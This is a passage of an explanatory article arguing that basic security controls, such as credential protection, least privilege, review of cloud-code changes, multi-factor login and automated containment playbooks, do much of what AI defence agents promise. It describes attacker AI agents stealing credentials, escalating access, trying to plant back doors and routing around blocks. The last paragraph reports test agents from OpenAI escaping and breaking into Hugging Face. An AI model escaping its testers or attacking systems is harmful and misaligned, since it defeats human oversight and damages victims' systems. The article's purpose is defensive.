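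A fixed rule is enough to handle some alerts. Windows keeps scrambled copies of passwords in memory after certain remote logins, and intruders steal them to reach other machines. Staff almost never trigger the alert for this theft by accident, so MalwareTech recommends that security software immediately isolate the machine and lock the account. Most such software can already do that without a language model.

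Prevention can work even better. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps intruders from getting those passwords, and another, LAPS, gives every machine a different administrator password. A firewall can also stop employees' laptops from connecting to each other. These measures work equally well against fast and slow attackers.

The 10-hour attack shows how much such basic measures might help. The table pairs the attack's main steps with measures that need no AI agent, most of them based on Unit 42's advice.

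| What the attacker's agents did | Measure that could have blocked or limited it |
|---|---|
| Found passwords written into the company's code | Keeping passwords out of code |
| Used what they found to reach the main administrator passwords | Giving each account only the access it needs |
| Tried to plant back doors in the code that sets up cloud systems | Requiring review before that code changes |
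| Ran the victim's own AI services with stolen keys | Limits on use, and alerts when an unfamiliar account appears |

The company's existing controls on changes to its cloud code stopped the back doors. The other measures might have failed, because agents can look for another route when one is blocked. Still, Palo Alto Networks (2026) found that preventable gaps materially enabled more than 90% of the breaches it investigated. It sells products to close those gaps, but it also sells AI defences, so it has no obvious reason to favour the basics over agents.

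Unit 42's advice on containment doesn't depend on agents either. It recommends automated playbooks that revoke passwords, end sessions, freeze software releases and isolate cloud accounts at the same time.

A second login step would stop most password spraying, another common method, in which attackers try a few common passwords on many accounts. Knutsson (2026), in *AI-powered cyberattacks fuel 'Black October' fears*, reports that Microsoft documented hackers using password spraying and automated tools to get into cloud systems in under three hours. The extra step does less against thieves who steal a live session token, the piece of data that keeps a user logged in, because they don't have to log in. Companies can limit that damage by making sessions expire sooner.

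Faster patching matters most for the small share of flaws that attackers exploit. A company that prioritizes patches by evidence of exploitation has far fewer urgent ones than a company that treats every severe flaw as an emergency.

Somebody still has to investigate ambiguous alerts, such as the accountant's login from Brazil. Cheap attacks on more companies will probably produce more of them. The rising workload is therefore a stronger argument for agents than attackers' speed is, and it supports agents that gather evidence and rank alerts. Justifying agents that disconnect machines also requires showing that faster attacks make it more valuable to act sooner and that no fixed rule can handle the case.

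The risk of waiting also depends on what a team does in the meantime. MalwareTech says executives look for substitutes because hardening a network is slow, expensive and disruptive. A team that postpones agents but spends the year on passwords, patches and playbooks may end up safer than one that buys an agent and neglects them. A team that neither adopts agents nor does this work becomes more exposed as attacks get cheaper.

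Even with these measures, defenders who wait miss out on experience with AI. When OpenAI's escaped test agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff first tried a closed AI model, but its safety rules blocked their request. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to help fend off the attack. A team that had already tested its models on old incidents would know which ones block such requests and could have a replacement ready before an attack.
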